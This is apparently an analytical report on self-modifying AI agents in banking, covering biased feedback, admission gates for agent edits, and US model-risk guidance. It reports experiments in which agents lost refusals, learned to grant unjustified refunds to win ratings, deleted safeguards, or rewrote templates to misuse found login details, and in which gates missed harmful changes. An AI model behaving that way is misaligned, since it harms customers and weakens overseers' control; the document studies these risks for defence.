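Suppose a bank's agent decides 1,000 disputes, of which 700 deserve a refund and 300 do not, and gets 5% of each group wrong. It wrongly refuses 35 customers and wrongly pays 15. If 40% of the wrongly refused customers complain successfully, and the bank's audits find one of the 15 wrong refunds, the agent receives 14 corrections towards paying and one towards refusing. If each correction shifts its rules by the same amount, the rules stop shifting only when the two kinds of correction balance, which at these rates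 of discovery means six wrong refunds for every wrongful refusal. The rules therefore become too loose even though each correction is accurate.

The real bias may be stronger. Some customers complain about refusals that were correct, and staff pay a few of them to end the dispute. The agent may record these payments as further reasons to pay. Dishonest customers can also complain in order to loosen a rule. Customers who complain are probably not a random group, since complaining takes time, confidence and a good command of the language.

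Defenders of learning agents have two fair points. In card disputes, the merchant often bears the cost of a refund and can contest it, so the bank does hear the merchant's side in some cases. More importantly, the bias does not always loosen the rules. A lender sees which of its borrowers default, but it never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. An agent that learned lending from those outcomes would tend to tighten its rules and refuse too many people. In general, an agent learns to avoid the mistakes its firm discovers, and whether its rules loosen or tighten as a result depends on the business.

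Managers who rely on complaints make the same error with a fixed system or with human staff. But a manager's proposal to drop the proof requirement goes through change control, where a tester can catch the effect before it reaches customers.

The remedy is to teach the agent from a random sample that includes paid claims as well as refused ones. Checking 5% of the 1,000 disputes would find, on average, about two of the wrongful refusals and one of the wrong refunds. These are in roughly the right proportion, but they give the agent two or three lessons instead of 15, so it learns about six times more slowly. Much of the apparent speed of learning from complaints comes from their bias.

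### Like customers, different weeks

On Tuesday a customer with no cancellation email disputes a $60 subscription charge, and the agent refuses a refund. On Wednesday a reviewer overturns a similar refusal, and the agent writes its new rule. On Thursday another customer brings the same facts as the first and gets her money back, only because somebody else complained in between.

Even an approved policy change can mean that similar cases are decided differently before and after it. But an approved change has a date and a stated reason, and the bank can decide whether to reopen earlier cases. Without review, nothing prompts the bank to consider this. The consequences are more serious in lending. Steptoe points out that errors by an AI system may breach existing fair lending and consumer protection laws. A lender that cannot explain why its criteria changed in a given week will find it hard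 to show that the change did not disadvantage one group of applicants.

Fixed agents can also be inconsistent, because language models can give different answers to the same question. One version may refund a customer in the morning and refuse an identical request in the afternoon. But this inconsistency is stable, and the bank can measure it by giving the agent the same case many times, whereas a rule the agent writes for itself changes the average outcome.

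A bank can detect such a shift without checking whether any single decision was right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refund rate from 70% to 75%, a standard statistical test needs roughly 1,250 cases from before the change and as many from after. An agent that handles 500 cases a day would reach the second number in three days, but it would take four months for a type of customer that accounts for only ten cases a day. Monitoring therefore protects large groups of customers fairly well and small groups much less, although members of small groups may have the most reason to worry about unequal treatment.

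### Human staff also learn without approval

Supporters of learning agents can fairly ask why the bank applies this standard to software but not to people. An employee in the disputes team picks up habits from colleagues and from overturned decisions, and no risk officer approves each habit. Nobody demands 3,000 clean cases from a new employee, which would take 120 working days at 25 a day. Two employees may well treat the same customer differently.

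An agent's mistake can affect more cases than an employee's and be harder to notice. If 20 employees share 500 daily disputes equally, one who adopts a bad shortcut affects at most 25 cases a day. A bad rule in the agents' shared memory can affect all 500 from the next morning. Employees' mistakes are also partly independent, so one employee's odd decisions stand out against the others', whereas 500 decisions that follow the same rule look consistent. Galletti (2026) notes in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected actions can be hard to spot in real time and can compound while it keeps working.

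Firms also control staff learning more than the comparison suggests. Employees have refund limits, supervisors listen to a sample of calls, and policy changes reach staff through approved written guidance. An employee who drops the proof requirement for everyone has broken a rule. Under equivalent controls, an agent could improve how it searches files or phrases questions but could not change the criteria for a refund. Many compliance officers could probably accept that.

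An agent's new rule is easier to oversee than an employee's habit, because the rule is a line of text that a supervisor can read, date and delete, while a habit may stay invisible for years. The comparison with staff therefore supports letting agents learn in readable form and within limits, but it is a poor argument for leaving the text unread. Regulators have also been wary of the comparison. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested managing agents as "synthetic employees" (The Star, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026), but the final guidance dropped the idea.

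### Explaining a decision after the version is gone

A bank refuses a customer in March, and she complains in September. If the agent has rewritten itself daily, there have been about 180 versions between the refusal and the complaint. If the bank asked the current agent why it refused her, it would get a fluent answer based on rules that may not have existed in March.

Supervisors care about such cases because banks may have to explain individual decisions and remedy harmful errors. A US lender that turns down an applicant generally has to send an adverse action notice with the reasons. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's risk tiers depend partly on whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such a notice. After a harmful error, a bank may need to identify everyone affected, assess each person's losses and have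 somebody independent confirm that it has put things right. If a bad rule sat in the agent's memory from Monday to Thursday, the bank needs a list of the decisions that used it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* accordingly lists, among the considerations for banks, records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions.

This is the weakest of the five arguments against self-modification, because good record-keeping answers most of it. A memory of 5,000 short rules takes up about a megabyte, so a year of full daily copies takes up about 365 megabytes. For each decision, the bank also has to save the rules and documents that the agent retrieved and the model it used. With such records, a self-modifying agent's decisions are easier to account for than those of a fixed agent without them.

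Even with the March rules on file, the bank may be unable to rerun the March agent because the supplier may have withdrawn the model, and a rerun can produce a different result anyway. Damle notes that executives often cannot explain why an agent made a decision, since it relies on probabilistic models. This applies equally to fixed and changing agents. The bank may also lack a reason for the rule itself. A change request states why the bank wanted a rule, but a rule that the agent wrote may point only to the case that prompted it. The bank could then tell the customer which rule applied to her, but not why the rule was fair.

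### The cost of slow review

A known error keeps hurting customers while the firm reviews the correction. If a faulty instruction makes the dispute agent wrongly refuse refunds to ten customers a day, and the agent has found a correction, a 30-day approval process means 300 more customers lose their refunds. Compliance staff may overlook this harm because an examiner is more likely to ask about a bad change than about a good change that came late.

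Whether the bank should skip the review depends mostly on how fast it would notice a bad fix. Suppose one correction in ten is faulty and harms 50 customers a day until somebody finds it. If that takes 30 days, an immediate change harms 150 people on average (a tenth of 50 × 30), half as many as waiting would. At 60 days both options harm the same number, and beyond that waiting is better. Mondaq reports that ordinary control testing typically identifies failures months after the event, and with detection that slow, the compliance officer is right to insist on review. A bank that monitors outcomes daily and can reverse a change within three days would harm 15 people on average, and its officer would have a much weaker case.

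As a third option, the bank can usually withdraw the agent's authority over the affected cases while the review runs. If the error affects only subscription disputes, and there are 50 a day, employees can decide them for 30 days. That is 1,500 cases, or 250 hours of work at ten minutes each, and no customer has to wait for the corrected rule. A sensible policy would therefore let the agent or any employee tighten the agent's limits at once, by stopping it or passing cases to a person, but require approval to widen them. Passing cases on causes delay, so this works for a few hundred hours of disputes but less well for a whole call centre.

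Formal rules already allow for urgency. In April 2026 US banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk, and FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that validation should generally come before first use, with exceptions for urgent business needs if the bank has compensating controls. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to the dispute agent only by analogy, but the same arrangement would suit an urgent correction. GFMA likewise asks that firms be free to update their controls iteratively in response to incidents, near misses and vendor changes.

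A broader reply is that caution about AI carries its own risks. The Financial Stability Board warned in its draft that firms which do not adopt AI may be less able to monitor and manage financial fraud, and PYMNTS reports that the final version lists reduced competitiveness and a weaker defence against cyber threats. These are good reasons to use AI, but a bank with a fixed agent is already using it. If the bank refuses self-modification, its agent still learns, but only after review. For refunds the loss is probably small. If the agent drafts 30 rules a week and an officer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes five hours, and each rule starts to help about a week late. In fraud detection a week can matter much more, because criminals change their methods as soon as a bank blocks the old ones. There it may be better to let the system immediately add new grounds for holding payments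 and have a person review them the next day, since the bank can release a held payment but often cannot recover a stolen one.

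## Experiments on agents that change themselves

Researchers have run simulations in which some agents modified themselves freely and others could make only the changes that passed an admission gate, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after. Most of the ungated agents became less careful. The gates blocked many harmful changes but missed gradual losses that could not be seen in any single change.

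### Four routes to change without a gate

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their model weights, memory, tools or workflow while trying to get better at ordinary work. They call it misevolution when these changes cause unintended harm. For three of the four kinds of change, they measured caution by counting how often the agent refused the 160 requests to write malicious software in RedCode-Gen.

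| What changed | How it changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two small coding models trained on tasks they invented | Refused to write malware | 31.3% and 32.5% | 0.6% and 5.0% |
| Memory | A large coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, saved strategies from fixing bugs | Refused to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | An optimiser rearranged a coding agent's steps over 20 rounds | Refused to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% |
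| Tools | Eight models wrote tools and reused them on a second, riskier task | Second task done unsafely | No baseline | 65.5% on average |

The memory result matters most to a firm that keeps its model fixed. The agent worked on 50 software bugs in three rounds and saved what had succeeded. None of this work concerned malware, but with the notes in its prompt, the same model refused barely half of the requests it had almost always refused before. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the drop in refusals may come from the wording around the notes. The researchers first told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant, but later they also encouraged it to complete the task using lessons from earlier successes. A run with the new wording and an empty memory would separate the two effects.

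The workflow result shows that reading a change before approving it can miss a safety problem. The optimiser selected a workflow in which the agent writes three answers and a final step combines them. The final step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a malware request tends to be the most harmful one. A reviewer would probably not have spotted this by reading the workflow. When the researchers told the final step to pay attention to safety, the refusal rate recovered only to 13.1%.

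Agents were also poor judges of other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused 7% of the time, or 69% when the prompt told it to check for safety first. Even tools that an agent writes for protection can be faulty. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, more than a fifth of newly written safety tools contained vulnerabilities on average. A separate auditing agent reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with one model, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for finance tasks with another. (A language model judged which tools were faulty, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

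A coding benchmark only loosely represents customer service work, where an agent handling disputes is unlikely to be asked for malware. The refusal rates are evidence that practice at one task can make an agent less cautious at another, but they are of little use for estimating how often a bank's agent would mishandle a refund.

### Memory and refunds

Shao and colleagues also tested service work. Their motivating example is an agent that notices that refunds correlate with good ratings and starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for them. To test for this, they wrote 40 cases across sales, service, medicine and finance. In each case the agent saw six past interactions, three successes and three failures, and then had to answer a new request. The service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. With these memories, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini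 2.5 Pro acted against the customer's or the firm's interests in more than 60% of cases, while no model did so without them.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 11 newer models. The table gives the median model's rate of unsafe answers in each field, calculated from its results.

| Field | No memory | Biased memory | Biased memory and a safety reminder |
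|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Service | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Medicine | 0% | 70% | 60% |
| Finance | 0% | 40% | 30% |

In the service cases, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 100%, and a reminder in the prompt made no difference. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field. So the weakness is not inevitable, and a firm cannot assume that one supplier's model will behave like another's. The samples are small. The rates imply ten cases per field, and finding no unsafe answers in ten cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The two studies also come from the same laboratory and share authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

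The researchers wrote the misleading memories themselves, so these tests measure how readily an agent follows a biased history, not how often such a history arises. One further run by Shao and colleagues addresses the second question. One copy of a model, Qwen2.5-72B, played customers while another copy served them for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave the service agent ten test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to please people. A bank that tested this agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. This was a single run with a simulated customer, but the lesson the agent learned resembles the rule that the hypothetical agent drew from the overturned $60 refusal.

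Agents can also become less safe by learning from harmless experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored memories only from harmless tasks, and researchers attacked them every 20 steps. The attacks succeeded much more often after the first stages, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

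Mistaken memories can make an agent too strict as well as too generous. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of memory risks, includes a service case in which an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and also grants them for parcels that customers signed for. In another case, an agent reads that people with many returns are cheats and automatically declines their claims. In a third, an agent recalls that cheap gifts carry no warranty and rejects every repair request for a gift. An audit that samples only approved refunds would miss the last two errors.

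Liu and colleagues also report a case in which self-modification did not reduce safety. They let agents read and post for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and edit the file that holds their core instructions. They then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. The attacks succeeded less often on all four, probably because much of the popular discussion on Moltbook was about security. The largest drop was from 53% to 33%, while two of the other models each showed a drop of a single attack. An agent's changes seem to depend heavily on what it reads, which a firm only partly controls when the text comes from customers.

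### Agents that rewrite a firm's policy

An agent can also change less noticeably, by repeatedly tidying its own instructions. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) tested this by having two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, rewrite the policies of an airline and a retailer 30 times without any feedback. The policies come from τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test with 164 tasks in these two fields. Each model also wrote ten policies given only the topic, which showed what it includes in such a policy by default.

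The rewritten policies drifted towards what the models would have written anyway. After 30 rounds, Luna's version kept 73% of the items that appeared in all of its own policies but only 45% of the items that it would not have included. Sol's version kept 87% and 66%, respectively. The unexpected items, such as an unusual time limit, are what make a policy specific to a firm.

The lost items mattered to customers. When the researchers restored the unexpected items, Luna solved 48.2% of the tasks and Sol 37.8%. When they restored the other lost items instead, Luna solved 23.2% and Sol 19.5%. Most firms would give an agent some feedback, which might restore a missing rule. But unusual rules often apply to few cases, so a missing one may go unnoticed for a long time.

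### Confining change to the harness

Akhtyamov proposes confining change to the harness and permitting edits only to instruction text, the logic of tool calls, and the choice and arrangement of components. Each component, or typed primitive, is a named unit that does one job, such as checking who owns a company, and can be tested separately. The proposal does not include edits to memory, so it would exclude an agent that writes its own lessons, like the one Tablan and colleagues built, unless the firm treated each lesson as an edit to the instructions.

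Under this bound, an agent can learn only what its instructions and components can express, and engineers must do the rest. The bound also does not make changes safe, since the optimiser that cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6% left the model's weights alone too. But the firm can read and reverse the edits, and it has a list of possible changes that it can describe to a regulator in advance.

Two search loops propose the edits and submit them to the same gate. After every 500 cases, a local loop groups the errors that staff have found, takes the three most common groups and tries up to three small edits for each, such as raising one threshold. If three rounds in a row produce no acceptable edit for a group, a global loop tries up to six replacements for the whole component from a fixed library.

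Before any change goes live, the gate records its decision, whether approval or refusal. Each record identifies the old and new versions by a digital fingerprint and contains the fingerprint of the previous record, so deleting or reordering an entry visibly breaks the chain. Akhtyamov checked 540 logs containing 43,814 records and found all of them intact. The log shows which change the gate admitted and why. In this test, however, an automatic service approved each deployment, with no person involved.

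### The admission test, term by term

The gate replays stored cases with known correct answers through the old and new versions of the agent. The hypothetical bank replays 8,000 old disputes, of which 1,000 deserved a refund. The current agent gets 7,800 right. Staff have noticed too many wrongful refusals, and the agent proposes a looser rule on proof.

The first condition asks whether the change really reduces the kind of error that prompted it. It uses only the cases in which that error is possible, here the *n* = 1,000 that deserved a refund. Let *b* be the number that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, and *c* the number that went the other way. The gain is

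*g* = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

If *b* = 60 and *c* = 20, the gain is 40/1,000, or 4 percentage points. Some of that may be luck, so the gate estimates the uncertainty. Each case counts as +1 if the new version fixed it, −1 if the new version broke it and 0 otherwise. The variance of the average of these scores is

*v* = (*b* + *c*) / *n*² − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*³

The first term is 0.00008 and the second is 0.0000016, so *v* = 0.0000784 and its square root is about 0.89 points. A change passes if *g* − 1.96√*v* > 0, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. Here the lower bound is 4 − 1.74, or about 2.3 points, so the change passes.

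Under the second condition, the new version may give wrong answers in at most 0.5% of the cases that the old version answered correctly, which is 39 of 7,800. Suppose the looser rule gets 50 of these cases wrong, made up of the 20 wrongful refusals already counted and 30 undeserved refunds. That is 0.64%, so the gate blocks the change.

The change would have fixed 60 cases and broken 50, a net gain of ten correct answers for the bank. But the gate gives more weight to customers whom the agent already treats correctly, so it rejects the change. A compliance officer could defend this policy choice, but it slows improvement.

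### What the gate did in simulation

Akhtyamov tested the gate on a compliance task in lending. A simulated agent receives 23,000 alerts that a customer's name matches a list, such as a list of politically exposed people, and must flag or clear each case. Partway through, the supervisor reinterprets the rule by raising the ownership threshold, dropping some types of match, or measuring ownership along a whole chain of companies. (Someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 30% of the borrower would hold 18%.) Each reinterpretation makes the old agent flag too many people. Akhtyamov ran each one at three levels of severity, with ten random repetitions per level, for a total of 90 runs.

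| Arrangement | Changes proposed | Admitted | Harmful on stored cases the gate did not use | Runs with over 10% of flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with up-to-date labels | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| No gate, only fewer visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |
| Gate with out-of-date labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |

Without the gate, the system accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the feedback was lopsided, as complaints are, and the agent could improve its visible record by flagging less. When the supervisor dropped some types of match at medium severity, the ungated agent ended up missing an average of 80% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate looked perfect.

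One rejected change shows how the two conditions work together. The local loop proposed that the agent stop treating formal designations, the most serious type of match, as grounds for a flag. The change removed 287 false alarms and added four, a clear improvement on the first condition. But it would have introduced errors in 864 of the 6,696 cases the agent had answered correctly, or 12.9%, so the gate rejected it. The global loop later found the right replacement, which cut false alarms by 26 points and introduced errors in only 0.31% of the correctly answered cases.

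The third row of the table shows that stored cases can block a correct repair if they still carry the answers that were right under the old rule, because the repair's new answers count as mistakes. In the experiment, the gate rejected the exactly right version 470 times. A person therefore has to write the new rule in a form that a computer can apply to old cases before the agent can adapt. *CARE* (2026), which sets out a method for self-improving customer-service agents, likewise defines the correct action relative to the procedures, tools and instructions in force. A survey, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), adds that after a firm tightens its rules, old test scores can keep an unsafe earlier version in circulation unless the firm tests that version again.

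The gate also blocked good changes, rejecting the correct repair in five of ten runs at the hardest setting for chains of companies. This happened because Akhtyamov built random errors into the simulation that reverse 2% of the agent's answers. When the old rule was wrong, a reversal made the answer right by accident, and the repaired rule then got the same case wrong. At this setting the repair changes roughly a fifth of all answers, so by this calculation it breaks about 0.5% of the previously correct ones, which is almost exactly the limit. Raising the limit to 1% let all ten runs recover without admitting a harmful change.

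These results may not carry over to a real agent. The data are synthetic, the agent is a fixed program with random errors, and the proposals come from a random search, with no language model involved. The library also contained the right replacement from the start, so the experiment tests whether the gate recognises a good change, not whether an agent could invent one. The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The cases for that check came from the same stream as the cases the gate used, so a change that passed on one half would nearly always pass on the other. The contrast with the 309 harmful changes is more informative.

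The simulation also gives each case the same random error under the old and new versions, so an edit that does nothing breaks nothing. A real model's errors vary between runs. If they did so at the same 2% rate, rerunning an unchanged agent would break about 2% of its previously correct answers, four times the limit, and the gate would reject every edit. The bank could run each case three times and take the majority answer, which would lower that figure to about 0.1% but triple the cost of running the cases.

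### Gates around real language models

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar et al., 2026) tests a gate that decides whether agents can keep the rules they write for themselves. The agents were built on four commercial models and tested on everyday app tasks, command-line work, and the airline and retail services of τ²-bench. When an agent performed badly, it wrote a rule to correct itself. The gate, which the agent could not edit, replayed up to three failed cases and up to two successful ones. It kept the rule if at least one failure improved by a set margin and no measured score on any replayed case fell by that margin. One of the researchers works at Capital One, the US bank, which states that it neither uses the method nor plans to.

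The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Of the 383 it rejected after a replay, 211 fixed the problem that prompted them but broke a case that used to work. A firm that checked only whether a new rule fixed the original problem would have accepted all 211. This is the best evidence from real models that sensible corrections often have side effects.

The gate probably missed many others, because it checked so few cases. If a rule breaks one in ten of the cases that used to go well, a gate that replays two of them at random has an 81% chance of missing the damage. Where replay was impossible, the gate only checked whether the original problem recurred over the next three sessions, which cannot reveal side effects.

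With the gate and the self-written rules, the average score rose slightly in all 16 comparisons, but the improvement was statistically clear in only two. In the eight customer-service comparisons, it ranged from 0.012 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spending rose by 72%, and the tasks took between 1.7 and 7 times as long. A bank could run the checks after the conversation to spare the customer the wait, but the agent would then learn more slowly. The study did not test agents with the same rules and no gate, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the gate.

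The agents were also inconsistent across repeated attempts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and no self-modification, the retail agent solved 38% of tasks on the first attempt but only 12.5% on all four attempts. It therefore later failed at least once on two thirds of the tasks it had solved the first time. If a gate replays each case only once, much of this variation will be mistaken for the effect of a new rule, making the rule look better or worse than it is.

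Rules that pass the gate one at a time can still do harm together. In the app tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna started 0.017 ahead of the unmodified version and ended 0.016 behind it, while its active rules, each of which had passed the gate, grew from 13 to 70. The researchers suggest that the rules either crowded the model's context or gave conflicting guidance, but their data cannot distinguish between the two. Other agents did not decline in this way, so a growing rulebook is a risk but does not always make an agent worse.

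*HarnessX* (2026), a system for building and improving harnesses, had a similar problem even though its gate was stricter, rejecting any edit that broke even one task the agent had previously solved. On τ³-Bench, a later benchmark related to τ²-bench, five edits of the same kind passed in a row, and after the sixth the score fell by 14%. The first five had made parts of the harness depend on one another in ways too small for the gate to detect. A comparison with the last validated version would have been more likely to detect the build-up.

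### Safeguards that look unnecessary

A gate can also let an agent discard protections that still matter. Suppose the bank's dispute agent has two instructions against fraud. It must call the customer back before changing the account that receives a refund, and it must never pay into an account opened in the past week. If either instruction alone stops most thieves, a test will show no harm when the agent deletes the other. The agent may even run faster with shorter instructions.

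In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave agents four overlapping safeguards against one kind of harm, such as using another person's login details, and then proposed deleting the safeguards one by one. In 27 runs with a DeepSeek model, a gate that accepted any improvement in task success let through 48% of the deletions, mostly by chance, and five of its six runs ended without effective protection. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement let through 4%, and all six of its runs stayed protected.

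Significance tests did not help when a safeguard got in the way of the work. In a second environment, where the safeguards used up steps that the agent needed, the stricter gate accepted half of the deletions that brought a real gain. More testing made this worse. At one setting for the number of steps the safeguards used, agents tested on 20 tasks at a time kept their protection in all six runs, while agents tested on 40 lost it in all six, because the larger test could detect a smaller gain. A bank that scores its agent only on how many disputes it settles should expect the same, since safeguards such as calling a customer back take time.

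The loss may become visible only when the model changes. One gate checked for harm as well as success and still accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its original model and in 57.5% with a weaker one. This matters when a provider updates its model or a firm sends simple queries to a cheaper one. The bank could approve every edit properly and see no harm, then lose its protection when it switches models.

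So and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to freeze the safety instructions and let the agent edit only the rest. In four runs this preserved the text, gave the best task results of any arrangement in which a model wrote its own edits, and left 1.9% misuse under the weaker model. But freezing the text does not guarantee that the agent will behave as before. A widely used prompt optimiser kept every safety rule word for word, but in two of three runs it rewrote a nearby template to tell the agent to log in with whatever details it found in its notes. The agents from those two runs then misused login details under a weaker model.

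The second remedy is to test each edit by removing each remaining safeguard in turn, and to accept the edit only if the agent stays safe every time. No run with this test lost protection, but keeping the safeguards lowered task success by 35 points in the environment where they slowed the work.

Tablan and colleagues use a softer form of freezing in their simulated bank. Their agent's instructions forbid it to contradict, weaken or add exceptions to any memory marked as a verified rule. If experience seems to conflict with such a rule, the agent must save a separate note about the conflict, which a reviewer can read. But the restriction is only an instruction to the model, so a firm that wants a guarantee would have to block the edit in software.

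The experiments on lost safeguards covered two environments with one kind of harm each, and in most runs the researchers proposed the deletions themselves. The results show what a gate can miss, but not how often agents in use lose their protections. Strong models did not need written safeguards to avoid the harms tested on τ²-bench, so the danger is probably greatest for firms that use small, cheap models.

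## What the rules say about changing a system already in use

A firm's own gate can miss harmful changes, so it matters who decides when a change needs a fresh review. US banks mostly decide for themselves, because no banking text sets a binding test for customer service agents. The European Union has a binding test, but it covers few customer uses and does not apply until December 2027. The most developed rules come from outside finance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve a range of future changes before the manufacturer makes any of them.

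### US banking guidance from 2011 to 2026

For 15 years, US banks took their standard for managing model risk from SR 11-7, an April 2011 Federal Reserve letter containing guidance written jointly with the OCC. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. People who neither built nor used a model were to validate it, or at least critically review the validation. After launch, a bank was to review each model at least once a year and verify that any use beyond the original scope was valid. The same standards covered models bought from vendors.

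The full guidance dealt with change more directly. Material changes to a model needed validation too, and a bank was supposed to let only approved parties alter the model's code and to log every alteration. The hypothetical bank's dispute agent could have met that standard only if the bank had counted the agent as an approved party or had not treated the agent's self-written rules as code. An examiner would probably have questioned either choice.

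The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) also warns that feedback from a bank's own staff tends to be one-sided, because people who use a model rarely challenge a result that favours them. At the bank, the card-services department would probably be quicker to question a self-written rule that raised the cost of refunds than one that wrongly refused customers. Customer complaints have the opposite bias.

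It is doubtful that the dispute agent would have counted as a model, because the definition allowed qualitative inputs but required a quantitative output, and a decision to refuse a refund is not obviously an estimate. For tools outside the definition, the agencies asked in a footnote for "a rigorous control process". SR 11-7 was advisory, but the agencies wrote that all banks should make their policies consistent with it.

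### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text that leaves more to each bank's judgment. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

| Question | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| When to review a model in use | At least once a year, and after material changes | Depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical constraints |
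| Who validates | People independent of development and use, or under their critical review | Depends on the rigour of the review, whatever the organisational structure |
| Use beyond the original purpose | Verify that the extension is valid | Consider additional analysis and review existing controls |
| AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Ignoring the guidance | Conflicts with supervisory expectations | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |

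The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists practical constraints, as well as the frequency and scope of changes, among the factors that affect how often a bank validates a model. A compliance officer can therefore argue that a model that changes every night needs checking more often than one that changes once a year, and the business unit can reply that nightly validation is impractical.

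The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance covers a conventional fraud detector that engineers retrain every night but not the dispute agent, even though the agent's changes are harder to test. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. The agencies did write that a bank's existing risk management practices should determine the controls for tools that the guidance does not cover. A bank could therefore apply the 2026 principles to its agent voluntarily, or adopt something stricter.

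The guidance is more explicitly advisory than its predecessor, but under its footnotes supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. If the agent's own rule made it reject valid disputes, the bank's legal risk would come from consumer protection law, and its validation schedule would matter mainly as evidence of carelessness.

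OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists other documents that the agencies withdrew the same day, including a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), that statement clarified the flexibility for rapid updates, and the agencies did not replace it. These models now fall under the general guidance, which is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

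### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners, which it expects to update regularly (OCC, 2026). The framework is advisory, but it is the closest US banking has to a text about agents that change.

The OCC suggests that a bank assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the assessment's factors include the consequences of a decision, how easily the bank can reverse it, the agent's autonomy and the scope of its permissions. A bank may also decide how often and how independently to validate an agent based on how quickly it changes and how much it relies on "continuously updated models". Steptoe adds that validating a system once may not be enough if prompts, model updates or a vendor's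 modifications change its behaviour.

An agent that rewrites its own memory fits that description, and the framework does not forbid one. But examiners who follow it would expect the bank to have decided in advance which changes are material. Mayer Brown advises banks to put any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy through change control. This is sound advice, but it would not cover the refund rule that the dispute agent wrote for itself, because the agent's tools, data access and $50 limit all stay the same while it pays customers it used to refuse. To catch such a change, the bank would have to define materiality by outcomes as well as permissions. For example, it might treat any edit as material if replaying stored disputes shows that the edit alters more than 0.5% of decisions.

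How much control a use needs also depends on its risk tier. According to Legal 500, the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, the most critical of four tiers, and customer messages that an agent initiates in Tier 2. The dispute agent might also belong in Tier 2, although the bank could argue for a lower tier because it can correct a $60 mistake cheaply. That argument would be weaker if the refund limit rose to $5,000. Similarly, the OCC suggests that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it reaches customers.

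Provider updates can also be material changes. According to National Law Review, existing suppliers may modify a model or introduce agents without any change to the contract. A bank can review such changes before they take effect only if the contract requires notice and lets the bank refuse or postpone them.

### What US examiners ask in the meantime

When the three agencies excluded agents in April, they promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including agents. Such a request invites comments but creates no duties. It was still a plan in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

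The FDIC has published a different request, about how it examines banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* quotes the agency as asking how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from "appropriately controlled experimentation". The FDIC accepts that banks may need to improve new tools iteratively before fully integrating them into critical systems, but an agent that edits itself while serving customers is already past that stage.

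CNA's sources said in June that AI came up in every bank examination, and that supervisors asked about vendors, human oversight, "kill switches" and who had the authority to intervene. By October, supervisors had turned to asking about agents. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported questions about the limits on agents, how banks monitor and approve their actions, and whether banks can track and audit the agents' decisions. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, who said regulators were gathering information and not yet prescribing what banks should do.

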